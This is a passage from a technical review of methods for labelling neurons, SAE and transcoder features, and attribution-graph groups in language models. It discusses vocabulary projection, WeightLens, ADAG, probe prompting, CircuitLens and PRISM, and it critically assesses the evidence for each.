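Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the output test "fairly noisy" and say the labels depend on the wording of the explainer's prompt. They did not distinguish between concepts a unit promotes and those it suppresses.

As a check on the judge, three graduate students did the same task for 100 features, and the model did at least as well as they did. Six students also rated labels for another 100 features directly. MaxAct again did better on inputs, VocabProj on outputs and the combination on both, but VocabProj's lead on outputs was smaller than expected, perhaps because people find it hard to notice a subtle shift across a dozen texts. The input ratings may also favour MaxAct, because the students compared its labels with the same passages the explainer had used.

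The researchers compared the MaxAct and VocabProj labels for 100 Gemma features. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together, as with "election year", and for another 23%, the VocabProj label was broader than the MaxAct label. The remaining 13% had no clear connection. These figures cover only labels that had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common among features in general.

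Agreement between a label based on a feature's inputs and one based on its output effects may be a useful sign that the label is good. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) found that, in image models, labels based on the top-activating images mostly scored higher the more closely they matched labels obtained by steering.

### Waking dead features

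Activation-based labelling is impossible if no passage in the dataset activates the feature. Researchers call such features dead, and in some SAEs for Gemma 2 they made up as many as 29% of the dictionary. A dead feature may be useless, or the dataset may not contain text that activates it.

A feature has an output direction whether or not any input activates it, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output evidence to search for inputs that activate dead features. They tried about 1,600 prompts on each of 1,850 dead features from Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, Gemini wrote 150 prompts from the feature's output-based labels, and the rest were random combinations of tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. Of the residual-stream features, 62% were activated by at least one prompt, compared with 9% of the feed-forward features.

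One of these features, in layer 23, promotes words about games and players. A line about "Player Agency" and branching narratives activated it, and when the researchers amplified it, the model wrote about game tutorials, consoles and a night of bowling. But in 73% of the successes, the prompt was only a start-of-text marker followed by one token.

The result shows that many features classed as dead can still fire. It is weaker evidence that their output-based labels describe what activates them, because a feature counted as a success if just one of about 1,600 attempts activated it. The researchers do not report how many features the same number of random tokens would have activated.

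### When to trust a vocabulary projection

Every output direction has ten highest-scoring tokens, even if the feature has nothing to do with words. Liu and Deng use three measures to identify features whose lists form a coherent group:

- Levenshtein similarity, which is high when few single-character changes turn one of the top ten tokens into another, as with "http" and "https";
- cosine similarity, which is high when the model's embeddings of those ten tokens point in similar directions;
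- top-100 entropy, which is low when a few tokens have much higher scores than the rest.

A feature has to pass a cutoff on all three. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. On average, 24.0% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 25.6% in Gemma 2 9B passed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost nothing in the first layers to more than 50% in the last.

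The percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs, which are set so that half of the features in the reference layer pass each measure. If the measures were unrelated, 12.5% of those features would pass all three. The pattern across layers is more reliable, because it stayed much the same when Liu and Deng moved the cutoffs anywhere between the 25th and 75th percentiles, with rank correlations of at least 0.95. A feature can also fail without being meaningless. For example, a feature that promotes "war", "troops" and "siege" could fail on spelling alone.

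Liu and Deng also checked whether the features that passed have the effect their lists suggest. They set each feature to zero on the text that activated it most and measured the change in the logit of the feature's highest-scoring token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer. It was between 0.02 and 0.13 for comparison features of similar size that were active on the same token but had no coherent list. This is good evidence that a coherent projection reflects a real effect, at least where the feature is strongly active.

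The projection is least reliable in early layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that VocabProj labels did better on the output test in deeper layers. Indirect paths matter more in early layers, and many features there seem to represent the word the model has just read rather than the word it will predict next. Liu and Deng found support for this in Llama. They multiplied each feature's encoder vector by the embedding matrix to list the tokens that should activate the feature. The share of features with coherent lists was very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. An early Llama feature may therefore have a clear meaning on the input side while its vocabulary projection looks like noise.

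In Gemma 2, an early-layer projection can also mislead by looking clear. Gemma uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them at the output, and the encoder and decoder vectors of its SAE features tend to be closely aligned. A direction that signals to later layers that the current word is X may therefore look in the projection as if it predicts X. This would explain why the projection of the layer 8 feature lists "primary" although the feature makes the model write "school". Choosing features for steering from such lists may produce the wrong effect, so Arad, Mueller and Belinkov recommend choosing them by their effect on the output, not by what activates them.

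A feature in any layer can have a clear role without producing a usable list of tokens. Features that redirect attention are one example. Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect the same of features that track position in a text, because the vocabulary has no token for "near the start of the paragraph".

### Labels from weights, checked with a forward pass

The weights can also supply the input side of a label. WeightLens, a method from *Circuit Insights*, uses them to label transcoder features without a text collection, and without an explainer model unless one wants to tidy up the wording. It works through the layers from the earliest to the latest:

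1. Multiply the feature's encoder vector by the embedding matrix and keep the tokens with unusually high scores as candidates.
2. Find features in earlier layers with unusually strong connections to this one, and add the tokens from their labels to the candidates.
3. Run the model on the candidates and keep only the tokens that activate the feature.
4. Reduce different forms of a word to one, and optionally add the tokens that the feature promotes.

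Step 2 depends on how transcoders are built. If an earlier feature has activation $a'$ and decoder vector $d'$, and the feature under study has encoder vector $e$, the earlier feature contributes

$$a'\,(d' \cdot e)$$

to the later one through the residual stream, leaving normalisation aside. Only $a'$ depends on the text, so a program can calculate $d' \cdot e$ once for every pair of features. This works from one block to the next because transcoders stand in for the blocks themselves. SAEs do not, so WeightLens does not apply to them directly.

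For GPT-2, a token becomes a candidate if its score is at least four standard deviations from the average. Even if the scores were normally distributed noise, one or two of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would be that far above the average for each feature. The forward pass in step 3 is meant to remove these chance candidates. Promoted tokens have no equivalent check, so *Circuit Insights* treats them as an optional part of the label.

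The method suits features that respond to a particular word wherever it occurs. The word's embedding enters the residual stream at its own position, where the encoder can read it directly or through earlier features that respond to the same word, so running the model on the word alone is a fair test.

Suppose a feature fires on "bank" only in sentences about rivers. The weights may make "bank" an obvious candidate, but the word alone doesn't activate the feature, because part of the activation has to come from "river" through attention. How strongly "bank" attends to "river" depends on both words and the rest of the sentence, so no fixed weight gives the size of that contribution. Step 3 therefore rejects "bank" and the feature gets no input label, which is a failure, but a safer one than labelling it "banks".

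WeightLens produced validated labels for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share was lowest in the middle layers, where more features depend on context. It partly recovered in later layers, where some features link a word to its usual continuation, as in "apologize for".

In a test on about 250 features per layer, a language model used each label to write sentences meant to activate the feature. WeightLens labels did as well as activation-based ones, or better. They did worse on purity, which measures whether the feature is active mainly on text that fits its label. A forward pass can show that a token is enough to activate a feature, but it can't rule out other triggers. For example, a feature with the validated token "apologize" may also respond to a pattern that no single token reveals.

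The features that WeightLens could not label also had poorer activation-based labels, so WeightLens mostly covers the easier cases. For features that depend on context, *Circuit Insights* proposes a companion method, CircuitLens, which traces contributions on real passages.

Labels from every method in the comparison, including the activation-based ones, were poor predictors of the effects of steering. *Circuit Insights* attributes this to redundancy. A transcoder feature adds only a small update to the residual stream, and other features can make similar updates, so changing one feature rarely has a large effect. The paper suggests intervening on groups of features or whole circuits instead.

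## Attribution-based labels in circuit graphs

Some units influence a prediction mainly by activating other units, and their top passages and promoted tokens don't show this. An attribution graph maps these connections for one output on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the units that mattered for the output, and the candidate next tokens. Its edges are attribution scores between nodes. A unit that matters on two tokens appears as two nodes. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", one hopes to find a path from "Dallas" through units for Texas to "Austin".

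The graph contains only numbers, so a reader can't interpret a path through neuron 10965 in layer 6 and neuron 4924 in layer 21 until someone labels the first neuron "Texas" and the second "say a capital". If either label is wrong, the explanation is wrong too, even if the attribution scores are accurate.

### Nodes and edges

Arora and colleagues traced such graphs for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They kept a neuron if its relevance, computed with their version of RelP, was at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits. If neurons $u$ and $v$ have activations $a_u$ and $a_v$, and $s_v$ is the attribution score of $v$ for the output, the edge from $u$ to $v$ and the flow along it are

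$$e_{uv} = a_u\,\frac{\partial a_v}{\partial a_u}, \qquad F_{uv} = \frac{e_{uv}}{a_v}\; s_v .$$

The edge from $u$ to $v$ estimates how much of $v$'s activation came from $u$, and the flow estimates how much of the output passed through that connection. Suppose $v$ has an activation of 4 and a score of 2, and the edge is 1. Then $u$ supplied a quarter of $v$'s activation, so the flow is a quarter of $v$'s score, or 0.5. The calculation stops gradients from passing through the feed-forward blocks between $u$ and $v$, so each edge measures a direct connection. Like the scores, the graph omits effects caused by changing where a head attends.

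To test whether a set of units $C$ is enough for a behaviour, Arora and colleagues set every other unit to its average activation. If $m(C)$ is the resulting difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, $m(M)$ the difference in the intact model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the difference with all units at their averages, then

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

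If the intact model has a difference of 5, the fully averaged model 1 and the circuit 4.6, the faithfulness is 0.9. A second test averages the circuit and leaves everything else intact, and the same formula should then give a value near 0. The circuit of about 200 neurons for the grammar task was nearly perfect on both tests, and neurons also came close to SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

Unlike an SAE circuit, a neuron circuit has no reconstruction error to include as an unlabelled node. However, it can have far too many edges for anyone to read. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to exceed a faithfulness of 80%.

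### Labelling a graph by hand

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built their circuits from SAE features because they considered neurons and attention heads too polysemantic to interpret. In one application, which depends directly on human labels, they improved a classifier by removing the features that a person judged irrelevant to its task. Anthropic's circuit-tracing papers of the same year used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. The Anthropic researchers also grouped features with similar roles into what are often called supernodes, and gave each group one name.

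According to *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), researchers arrived at these labels by reading the passages on which a feature was most active and the tokens that its output direction promoted or suppressed, then deciding what role the feature played. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that a full annotation takes one to two hours per graph.

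Annotators spend much of that time making judgements, starting with which units to leave out. In 15 graphs annotated for a public demonstration, people sorted an average of 34 features into about seven groups, whereas such graphs contain around 585 features after the pruning that Patel and colleagues used. Annotators also have to decide whether a feature represents Texas or prepares the model to write "Texas". *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) states that Anthropic's researchers knowingly kept some polysemantic features in a group because one of their meanings fitted the prompt.

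The hand-made groups for the Dallas question show the same kind of judgement. The graph had 257 neurons, from which Arora and colleagues picked 23 with especially meaningful automatic labels and sorted them into six groups:

- "capital";
- "state";
- "Dallas";
- "Texas";
- "say a capital";
- "say Austin".

One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three in the "say Austin" group has a label about words ending in "un". Both groupings are reasonable in a graph about Texas, but someone who saw only the neurons' top passages would not give them those names.

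Arora and colleagues call it "striking" that the six groups match those Anthropic had found in a different model. The match is less striking because they selected the neurons for their meaningful labels, knowing what Anthropic had found. The steering results are better evidence. Changing the activations of any group except "state" altered the model's top answer, and the changes fitted the groups' names. Suppressing "Texas", for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering a single neuron from "say a capital" switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

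Knowing the task can also help a person notice what an automatic label misses. One grammar task asks for the verb after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". A layer 17 neuron with a high score on the subject noun has an automatic label about words for qualities or categories. Arora and colleagues read the same top passages and concluded that the neuron responds to plural nouns in several languages. Unlike the automatic label, their reading explains why the neuron matters for choosing "have" over "has". However, they were looking for grammatical number, which made them more likely to find it.

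### How ADAG builds a label

ADAG replaces top passages with attributions computed on the prompts under study. For each neuron with activation $a$, it computes two lists of scores on each prompt:

$$I_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i}, \qquad O_w = a\,\frac{\partial \ell_w}{\partial a} .$$

The input attribution $I_i$ measures how much input token $i$, with embedding $x_i$, contributed to the neuron's activation. The output contribution $O_w$ measures how much the neuron raised or lowered the logit $\ell_w$ of a candidate next token. Unlike a vocabulary projection, $O_w$ includes effects that pass through later layers.

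ADAG then groups neurons that have similar scores on both sides. It computes the cosine similarity of two neurons' input attributions, and separately that of their output contributions, replaces negative values with zero, and takes the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{2\,S_I\,S_O}{S_I + S_O} .$$

If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is 0.18. Two neurons that both respond to "Dallas" but push "Austin" in opposite directions therefore tend to fall into different groups. ADAG averages $S$ over the prompts on which both neurons appear, then applies spectral clustering, a standard method for grouping items by similarity. The researcher chooses the number of groups.

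With 64 groups on the 50 questions about capitals, almost no pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10.3% of pairs for k-means, a simpler clustering method. The groups were also similar in size, but they weren't sharply separated. Their silhouette score was only 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, where a high score means that items resemble their own group much more than the next nearest one.

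Each group receives two descriptions. For the input side, an explainer model that Choi and colleagues trained for top passages reads the prompts with the most important words highlighted. For the output side, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, reads the prompts with a score from −10 to 10 beside each candidate next token. A simulator then predicts the scores from each description, and ADAG keeps the description whose predicted scores correlate best with the actual ones. Finally, a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, condenses the two descriptions into a name of a few words.

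### How local are top examples?

Arora and colleagues prefer attributions because the words that activate a unit may lie well before the highlighted token. To measure how often this happens, they took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found the 20 passages with the strongest positive activations and the 20 with the strongest negative activations for each neuron. The passages came from the first 128 tokens of 1,000 web documents. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers, and for less and less of it in later layers.

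The output side had a similar problem. A list of promoted tokens describes what a neuron would do at its own position, so it misses effects that attention carries to later tokens. On 100 documents, Arora and colleagues identified the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the actual next word. In the lowest layer, that neuron was at an earlier token more than half the time.

This is good evidence that the highlighted token is a poor guide to the cause. A reader with the whole passage might still find the cause, since labelling methods usually show more than eight tokens. The measurements also exclude the start-of-text token, which received most of the attribution in later layers. Arora and colleagues think attention heads attend to this token when nothing else is relevant. Their method holds attention weights constant, so it would also miss a word that activates a neuron only by changing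 which tokens a head attends to.

### Human and model labels for eight groups

Arora and colleagues compared ADAG's labels with a human expert's on eight hand-made groups from the Dallas graph. The expert saw the same examples as the explainer models and wrote descriptions of both sides. The table gives the correlations for the model's description first, then for the human's.

| Group | Input side (model / human) | Output side (model / human) |
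|---|---|---|
| state | 0.981 / 0.933 | 0.810 / 0.477 |
| Dallas | 0.941 / 0.784 | 0.946 / 0.610 |
| capital | 0.928 / 0.907 | 0.828 / 0.792 |
| Texas | 0.871 / 0.925 | 0.997 / 0.951 |
| location | 0.771 / 0.618 | 0.739 / 0.579 |
| say a capital | 0.797 / 0.853 | 0.727 / 0.518 |
| say a location | 0.465 / 0.545 | 0.846 / 0.656 |
| say Austin | 0.437 / 0.665 | 0.598 / 0.598 |
| Mean | 0.774 / 0.779 | 0.812 / 0.648 |

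The means on the input side are almost equal, but the human did better on all three "say" groups. These groups prepare the answer, so what activates them may be harder to describe than the word "Dallas". On the output side, the model scored higher than the human on seven of the eight groups and tied on the other.

The comparison favours the model in several ways. Its score is the best of 20 attempts, whereas Arora and colleagues mention no such selection for the human. In a separate test on input descriptions, they found that going from five attempts to 20 raised the scores substantially. A model also did all the scoring, and on the output side the same model had written the descriptions. A person might describe the effects just as accurately, but in words that are less useful to Claude Haiku for predicting numbers. The explainer and the simulator also work from the same prompts, so the scores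 don't show whether a description would hold on new ones. Eight groups from one graph are too few to establish whether the model or the human writes better labels in general.

### Removing a named group

Arora and colleagues also ran ADAG from start to finish on all 50 questions, without the hand-made groups. They then set the neurons in each resulting group to zero and recorded the model's answer. On the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%, and removing most groups hardly changed this. Three removals fitted the groups' names particularly well:

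- Without "capital city first token", the top answer became "Texas" at 93.4%.
- Without "Dallas Texas", "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%.
- Without "not[southern capitals]", a group that supposedly suppresses those capitals, "Austin" rose to 98.4%.

The labels look less reliable given the results for two other questions, whose correct answers are Sacramento and Atlanta. The table shows the model's top answer after each removal. The two approximate values in the first row come from groups whose removal seems to have changed nothing.

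| Group removed | Austin question | Sacramento question | Atlanta question |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Austin, 96.5% | Sacramento, about 94% | Georgia, about 63% |
| "capital city first token" | Texas, 93.4% | California, 87.1% | Georgia, 96.5% |
| the group named after the city and state | Austin, 52.7% | Sacramento, 89.1% | Georgia, 75.8% |
| "state name bias" | Austin, 94.1% | Sacramento, 74.2% | Atlanta, 43.6% |
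| "not[direct capital answers]" | Austin, 95.3% | Sacramento, 94.1% | Georgia, 80.9% |

The label "capital city first token" fits all three questions well, since the model names the state instead of the capital each time. "State name bias" fits the Atlanta question, where removing it corrects the model's mistake. On the Sacramento question, however, the lost probability goes mostly to "Los", presumably the start of "Los Angeles".

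The group "Dallas Texas" appears to supply the state in the first question, but removing "Los Angeles California" has much less effect on the second. Removing "Georgia Savannah" makes the model more likely to answer "Georgia", so that group is unlikely to be its only source for the state. Removing "not[direct capital answers]" lowers the probability of "Atlanta" from about 34% to 15.9%, although the name suggests it should rise. The group's longer description also mentions suppressing state names, which fits the rise of "Georgia", so the short name omits the more accurate part.

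The short names also vary between lists. Group 0 is "western state capitals" in one list and "Montana capitals" in another, and group 13 is "Oklahoma Tulsa" in one and "Ohio Oklahoma" in the other. The longer descriptions are therefore safer to rely on than the names in the graph.

Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to harmful medical advice from the same model and found groups of neurons that influenced how often the model gave it.

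### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo, who first posted their method in November 2025, label the features in a graph by testing them on new prompts. A language model writes four or five short probes that resemble the original prompt but vary its concepts. For the Dallas prompt, one probe is "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The program records where each feature's activation peaks on each probe, and fixed rules then assign the feature one of four roles:

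- It detects one particular word, if its peak falls on that word in at least 80% of the probes.
- It detects a family of related words, if its peaks fall on several content words.
- It represents a relationship, if its activity is spread across the probe.
- It promotes a word, if its peaks fall on words such as "is" and "the" just before that word.

No explainer model names the features, so anyone who doubts a label can trace it to a measurement and a threshold. Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds on a few trial graphs but did not test how much the groups depend on those thresholds.

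One feature shows why the extra prompts help. On the Dallas prompt it was weakly active on "is", which on its own might suggest that it detects that word. On the probes it was also active on "the" and "as", and most active on "the" just before "capital city", so the rules label it "Say (capital)". In the probe about Austin, however, it was quite active on the "is" before "Austin", so it may promote the names of capitals as well as the word "capital".

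For the Dallas prompt, the method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, while a human annotator put 21 features into five. The automatic groups carried 53% of the influence from input to output, compared with 30% for the human ones. This modest gain took more than 20 times as many features, which suggests that the human had picked out many of the important ones.

Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by trying to change the model's answer from another state's capital to Austin. They suppressed the features for the original city, state and capital and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. This worked for 40 of the other 49 states with the automatic groups, for 38 with the human ones, and for none with random features from the same layers. Amplifying the features with the most influence in the graph, whatever their labels, worked for at most six states.

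The controls show that the groups contain features that matter for the named concepts. The success rates are harder to interpret, because a swap counted as successful if any combination of the city, state and capital groups worked. Amplifying features that directly promote "Austin" should produce "Austin" even if the model doesn't normally use Texas as an intermediate step. Successes with the state group alone would be better evidence that it does.

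### Grouping by finished labels

The most recent of these methods, which Patel and colleagues published in August 2026, uses top passages again. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, labels each transcoder feature from five passages and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then groups the labels, given the prompt and the studied model's most likely answers. The process costs about five cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585.

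Patel and colleagues compared the automatic groups with those in the 15 human-annotated graphs. In one test, a model read a group's description and picked which one of ten features belonged to the group. It was right 66.6% of the time for the human groups and 80.8% for automatic groups of similar size. In another test, it picked which five of ten passages activated the group's features, and the scores were almost the same, at 81.8% and 81.7%. GPT-5 mini wrote the descriptions for both sets of groups, so these tests compare how people and the model sort features, not how well they name them.

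For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the method found a group for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing this group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its activations made the correct answer more likely. These interventions are more convincing than the names, because the model had instructions to preserve intermediate reasoning steps and could have inferred from the prompt that the step should be Texas.

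Such a method can miss intermediate steps that aren't words, such as those in addition. According to Anthropic's earlier work, language models add two numbers along parallel paths, one of which finds the last digit exactly while another estimates the size of the total. When Patel and colleagues labelled the graphs of about 200 additions, only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. About two thirds were named after visible tokens, such as "plus sign". Yet on a sample of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the passage test. Patel and colleagues point out that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it explains anything. For example, a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 will have top passages full of digits, and the label "digits" will pass both tests.

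The method also had more trouble with neurons than with transcoder features. On the questions about capitals, it placed 60.2% of the transcoder features in a group but only 21.6% of the neurons, which Patel and colleagues take as a sign that many neurons have no clear concept. The percentages exaggerate the difference, because the neuron graphs had about 148 units each and the transcoder graphs about 45, so the neuron graphs probably included more units of little importance. The method actually grouped slightly more neurons than features per graph (32 and 27). But the neuron graphs lacked some important groups. For a question about Burlington, the transcoder graph had a group for Vermont and the neuron graph did not. A circuit can therefore be harder to label with neurons than with SAE features, even when it needs as few of them.

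## Units that respond to several unrelated things

A label that correctly describes a unit's strongest activations can still be a false explanation of a prediction. For example, a hypothetical unit is active on two kinds of text in a corpus of a million passages. Its activation is between 5 and 10 on 2,000 passages about cold weather, and between 2 and 4 on 10,000 passages about frozen bank accounts. Its ten top-activating examples are all about snow, frost and January temperatures, so an explainer model labels the unit "cold weather", although five out of every six passages that activate it are about bank accounts.

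The model now receives the prompt "Police suspected fraud, so the bank froze her" and predicts "account". The unit's activation on "her" is 3, and its relevance to the prediction is 1.5 out of a logit of 12, more than any other unit in the layer. On this prompt the unit carries information about a blocked account and none about the weather. But anyone who looks up the label will conclude that the model used the idea of cold weather to predict "account", which sounds plausible because the model could be taking "froze" half literally. This explanation is false even though the score is correct and the label fits all ten examples, and a higher score would only make the explanation look more important.

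According to *Circuit Insights*, the same thing happens with real transcoder features. When one meaning dominates a feature's highest activations, labels based on the top passages almost always describe only that meaning.

Several checks would expose the error in the bank example:

- The activation on the prompt is 3, but no passage about the weather has an activation below 5.
- A backward pass from the unit's own activation highlights "bank" and "fraud" on the prompt, and words such as "snow" on the top passages.
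- In a random sample of ten passages that activate the unit, about eight would be about accounts. The chance that all ten would be about the weather is one in 60 million.
- A search for the passages where the unit is most relevant to the output "account" would find banking texts.

These checks show that the label is wrong for this prompt, but to find a better one, a researcher has to sort the unit's examples into groups and label each group separately.

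### Grouping examples by their causes

If a unit has two meanings, different earlier units should activate it in each case. Suppose three units in the layer below respond to temperatures, to banks and to the word "freeze". They contribute (5, 0, 2) to the unit's activation on one weather passage, (6, 0, 1) on another, and (0, 2, 1) on the prompt about fraud. The vectors for the two weather passages are 1.4 apart, and both are more than 5 away from the vector for the prompt. A clustering algorithm can therefore separate the weather passages from the prompt without information about what the texts mean.

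In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) developed this method for image classifiers. For each of the 100 images that most activated a unit, they scored every unit in the layer below by its activation times the gradient of the studied unit's activation. They then grouped the images by these scores using k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of a fixed number of cluster centres. Each centre becomes a "virtual neuron" with its own example images. For a new image, the nearest centre shows which of the unit's meanings is active.

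They tested the method on the second-to-last layer of three ResNet classifiers. One neuron's images separated into shaggy dogs and mazes, and another's into printed letters and orcas. To evaluate the groups, they cropped each image to the part that activated the neuron and compared the crops using CLIP, a model that gives similar images similar vectors. Grouping images by the causes of the neuron's activation produced tighter and better separated clusters than an earlier method, which grouped them by the activations of the neuron's whole layer, in all three networks and for any number of clusters from two to five. The result was almost as good as grouping the crops by their appearance with DINOv2, another vision model.

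The activations of a whole layer are less useful because they depend on everything in the picture. If a neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon, a boat or an aeroplane in the same picture also changes the layer's activations, even though it has nothing to do with that neuron.

CLIP is only a stand-in for human judgement, and Dreyer and colleagues did not test language models. In one of the three classifiers, splitting made a large difference for only a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons, so most of the others probably had one main meaning. The method would also fail on the unit in the bank example, because clustering can only separate meanings that are in the sample, and that unit's top 100 passages are all about the weather.

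### CircuitLens

CircuitLens, the method that *Circuit Insights* proposes for context-dependent features, begins with a wider sample. The researchers recorded each transcoder feature's highest activation on every sentence of a 24-million-token corpus, sorted these activations into 20 bins, and drew 100 for each feature. An activation in a bin with $n_b$ members has the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{n_b^{0.9}} ,$$

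so the whole bin has a weight of $n_b^{0.1}$. A bin with a thousand times as many members as another therefore gets only about twice as many places in the sample. This prevents the very common weak activations from crowding out the rare strong ones.

The next step is to remove words that did not contribute to the activation. If a feature with encoder vector $e$ is active on token $t$, an earlier token $s$ contributes

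$$c_s = \alpha_{ts}\,\big(e \cdot W_{OV}\,x_s\big)$$

through a given attention head. Here $\alpha_{ts}$ is the head's attention weight from $t$ to $s$, $x_s$ is the stream vector at $s$, and $W_{OV}$ is the matrix that turns this vector into the head's output. CircuitLens keeps the active token and the tokens with unusually large contributions, and replaces the rest with gaps. For one feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the active words had no clear general pattern. The remaining words, such as "the", "this", "former" and "latter", showed that the feature responds to things the text has already mentioned or marks as definite.

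CircuitLens then lists the earlier features and attention heads that contributed to each activation, and records how far back each head attended. It measures the similarity of two sentences as the number of contributors they share divided by the number that appear in either list. If one sentence has contributors for snow, temperature and "freeze" and another has contributors for banks, courts and "freeze", they share one out of five, so their similarity is 0.2. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN groups sentences that have enough close neighbours and leaves the rest as outliers. Unlike k-means, it doesn't require the number of clusters to be set in advance.

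An explainer model labels each cluster from the masked text, then combines the labels into one sentence of under 30 words. The evidence can also include the feature's effect on the output. To measure this, the researchers let the model under study continue the text for up to 15 tokens and calculated how much the feature contributed to each new token.

On texts about anatomy, one feature in layer 21 is active on words such as "and", "our", "in" and "the", which suggest no meaning. But the output evidence shows that it helps to produce names of body parts. After "flexion in", for example, the model wrote "knee". In a second cluster, the contributing features respond to dashes and hyphenated expressions, and in a third, to medical texts and abbreviations.

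The average number of clusters per feature was 1.05 in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. These are not counts of meanings, and the layer 0 average may reflect the method more than the features, because that layer has no earlier features to use as contributors. In layer 12, many features had one cluster and others had a great many. This layer also had the largest share of features for which every sentence was an outlier.

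The finished labels had mixed scores. With top passages from the same corpus of 2.3 billion tokens, CircuitLens labels were clearer than labels made without masking or clustering. Sentences written from them activated the right feature more reliably, with an average score across ten layers of 0.62 compared with 0.43. But purity, which falls when a feature is also active on texts outside its label, was almost the same, at 0.64 and 0.62. With the wider sample from the small corpus, purity was only 0.45. That corpus was about a hundred times smaller, so wider sampling may not be the cause, but these results don't show that it helps.

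The method is also slow. Analysing the inputs of 1,000 features took about eight hours on one graphics card, so analysing all 426,000 features of the Gemma transcoders on that card would take nearly five months.

### Grouping examples by meaning

There are cheaper ways to group examples. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, uses only the vector $x$ that a neuron receives and the neuron's input direction $k$. He multiplies them entry by entry:

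$$e = x \odot k .$$

The entries of $e$ add up to the dot product $x \cdot k$, so $e$ shows how much each coordinate of the stream contributed to the activation. Information that the neuron ignores is multiplied by weights close to zero, so it mostly disappears from $e$. Grouping by $e$ is still grouping by cause, but it needs no backward pass and doesn't identify the earlier units responsible.

Foote applied this to every neuron in GPT-2 small. The average distance was 0.21 within clusters and 0.73 between them, compared with 0.31 and 0.63 for clusters based on the stream vector $x$ alone. He measured each pair of distances in its own space, so the better separation doesn't prove that the groups are more accurate.

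In one neuron, examples of the main behaviour outnumbered those of a second one by almost 50 to 1, so a random set of 20 would miss the second behaviour about two times in three. Clustering makes it practical to collect many more examples, because a reader only has to look at a few from each group. However, Foote collected only examples with at least 75% of the neuron's maximum activation. For the unit in the bank example, this threshold would exclude every passage about accounts.

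Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, group texts by their overall meaning. For each unit, they take 1,000 texts spread evenly over the top 1% by average activation. A separate language model turns each text into a vector representing its meaning, and k-means divides the vectors into five clusters. An explainer model then labels each cluster from its 20 most activating texts. In the bank example, the top 1% would contain 10,000 passages, 8,000 of them about accounts, so the sample would include texts with both meanings.

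PRISM keeps all five labels and uses their average similarity to measure how polysemantic the unit is. OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM gave it labels about quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

To test a label, Kopf and colleagues had a model write texts that fit it and measured how often these texts activated the unit more strongly than control texts did. Chance would give a score of 0.5. The table compares the five PRISM labels with the single label from an earlier method. For GPT-2 XL, the earlier label was written by GPT-4, and for the other models it is the combined input and output label of Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

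| Units | Best of five labels | Average of five labels | Single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small, SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

PRISM's best label has an advantage over a single label because it is chosen from five. When Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons labels that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, while the average fell to 0.52, so comparing averages is fairer. On average, PRISM's labels for GPT-2 XL were about as good as GPT-4's single label, so five of them probably describe more of what the neuron does. For the other models, the average PRISM label did no better than the single label.

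Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons were easier to interpret than SAE features, but their test may be unfair to SAE features. Their score counts a tie as a failure, and a feature that is inactive on both texts ties at zero. This could explain how an average falls below 0.5.

Grouping by meaning works well when a unit responds to things from different topics, such as weather and banking. It works less well when the topic of a text does not indicate what makes the unit respond. The words "on the basis of" occur in texts about astronomy, law and cookery, so a unit that responds to them could get a separate label for each subject. Two different causes of a unit's response could also remain in one cluster if they occur within the same topic.

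### Sparse autoencoder features with several meanings

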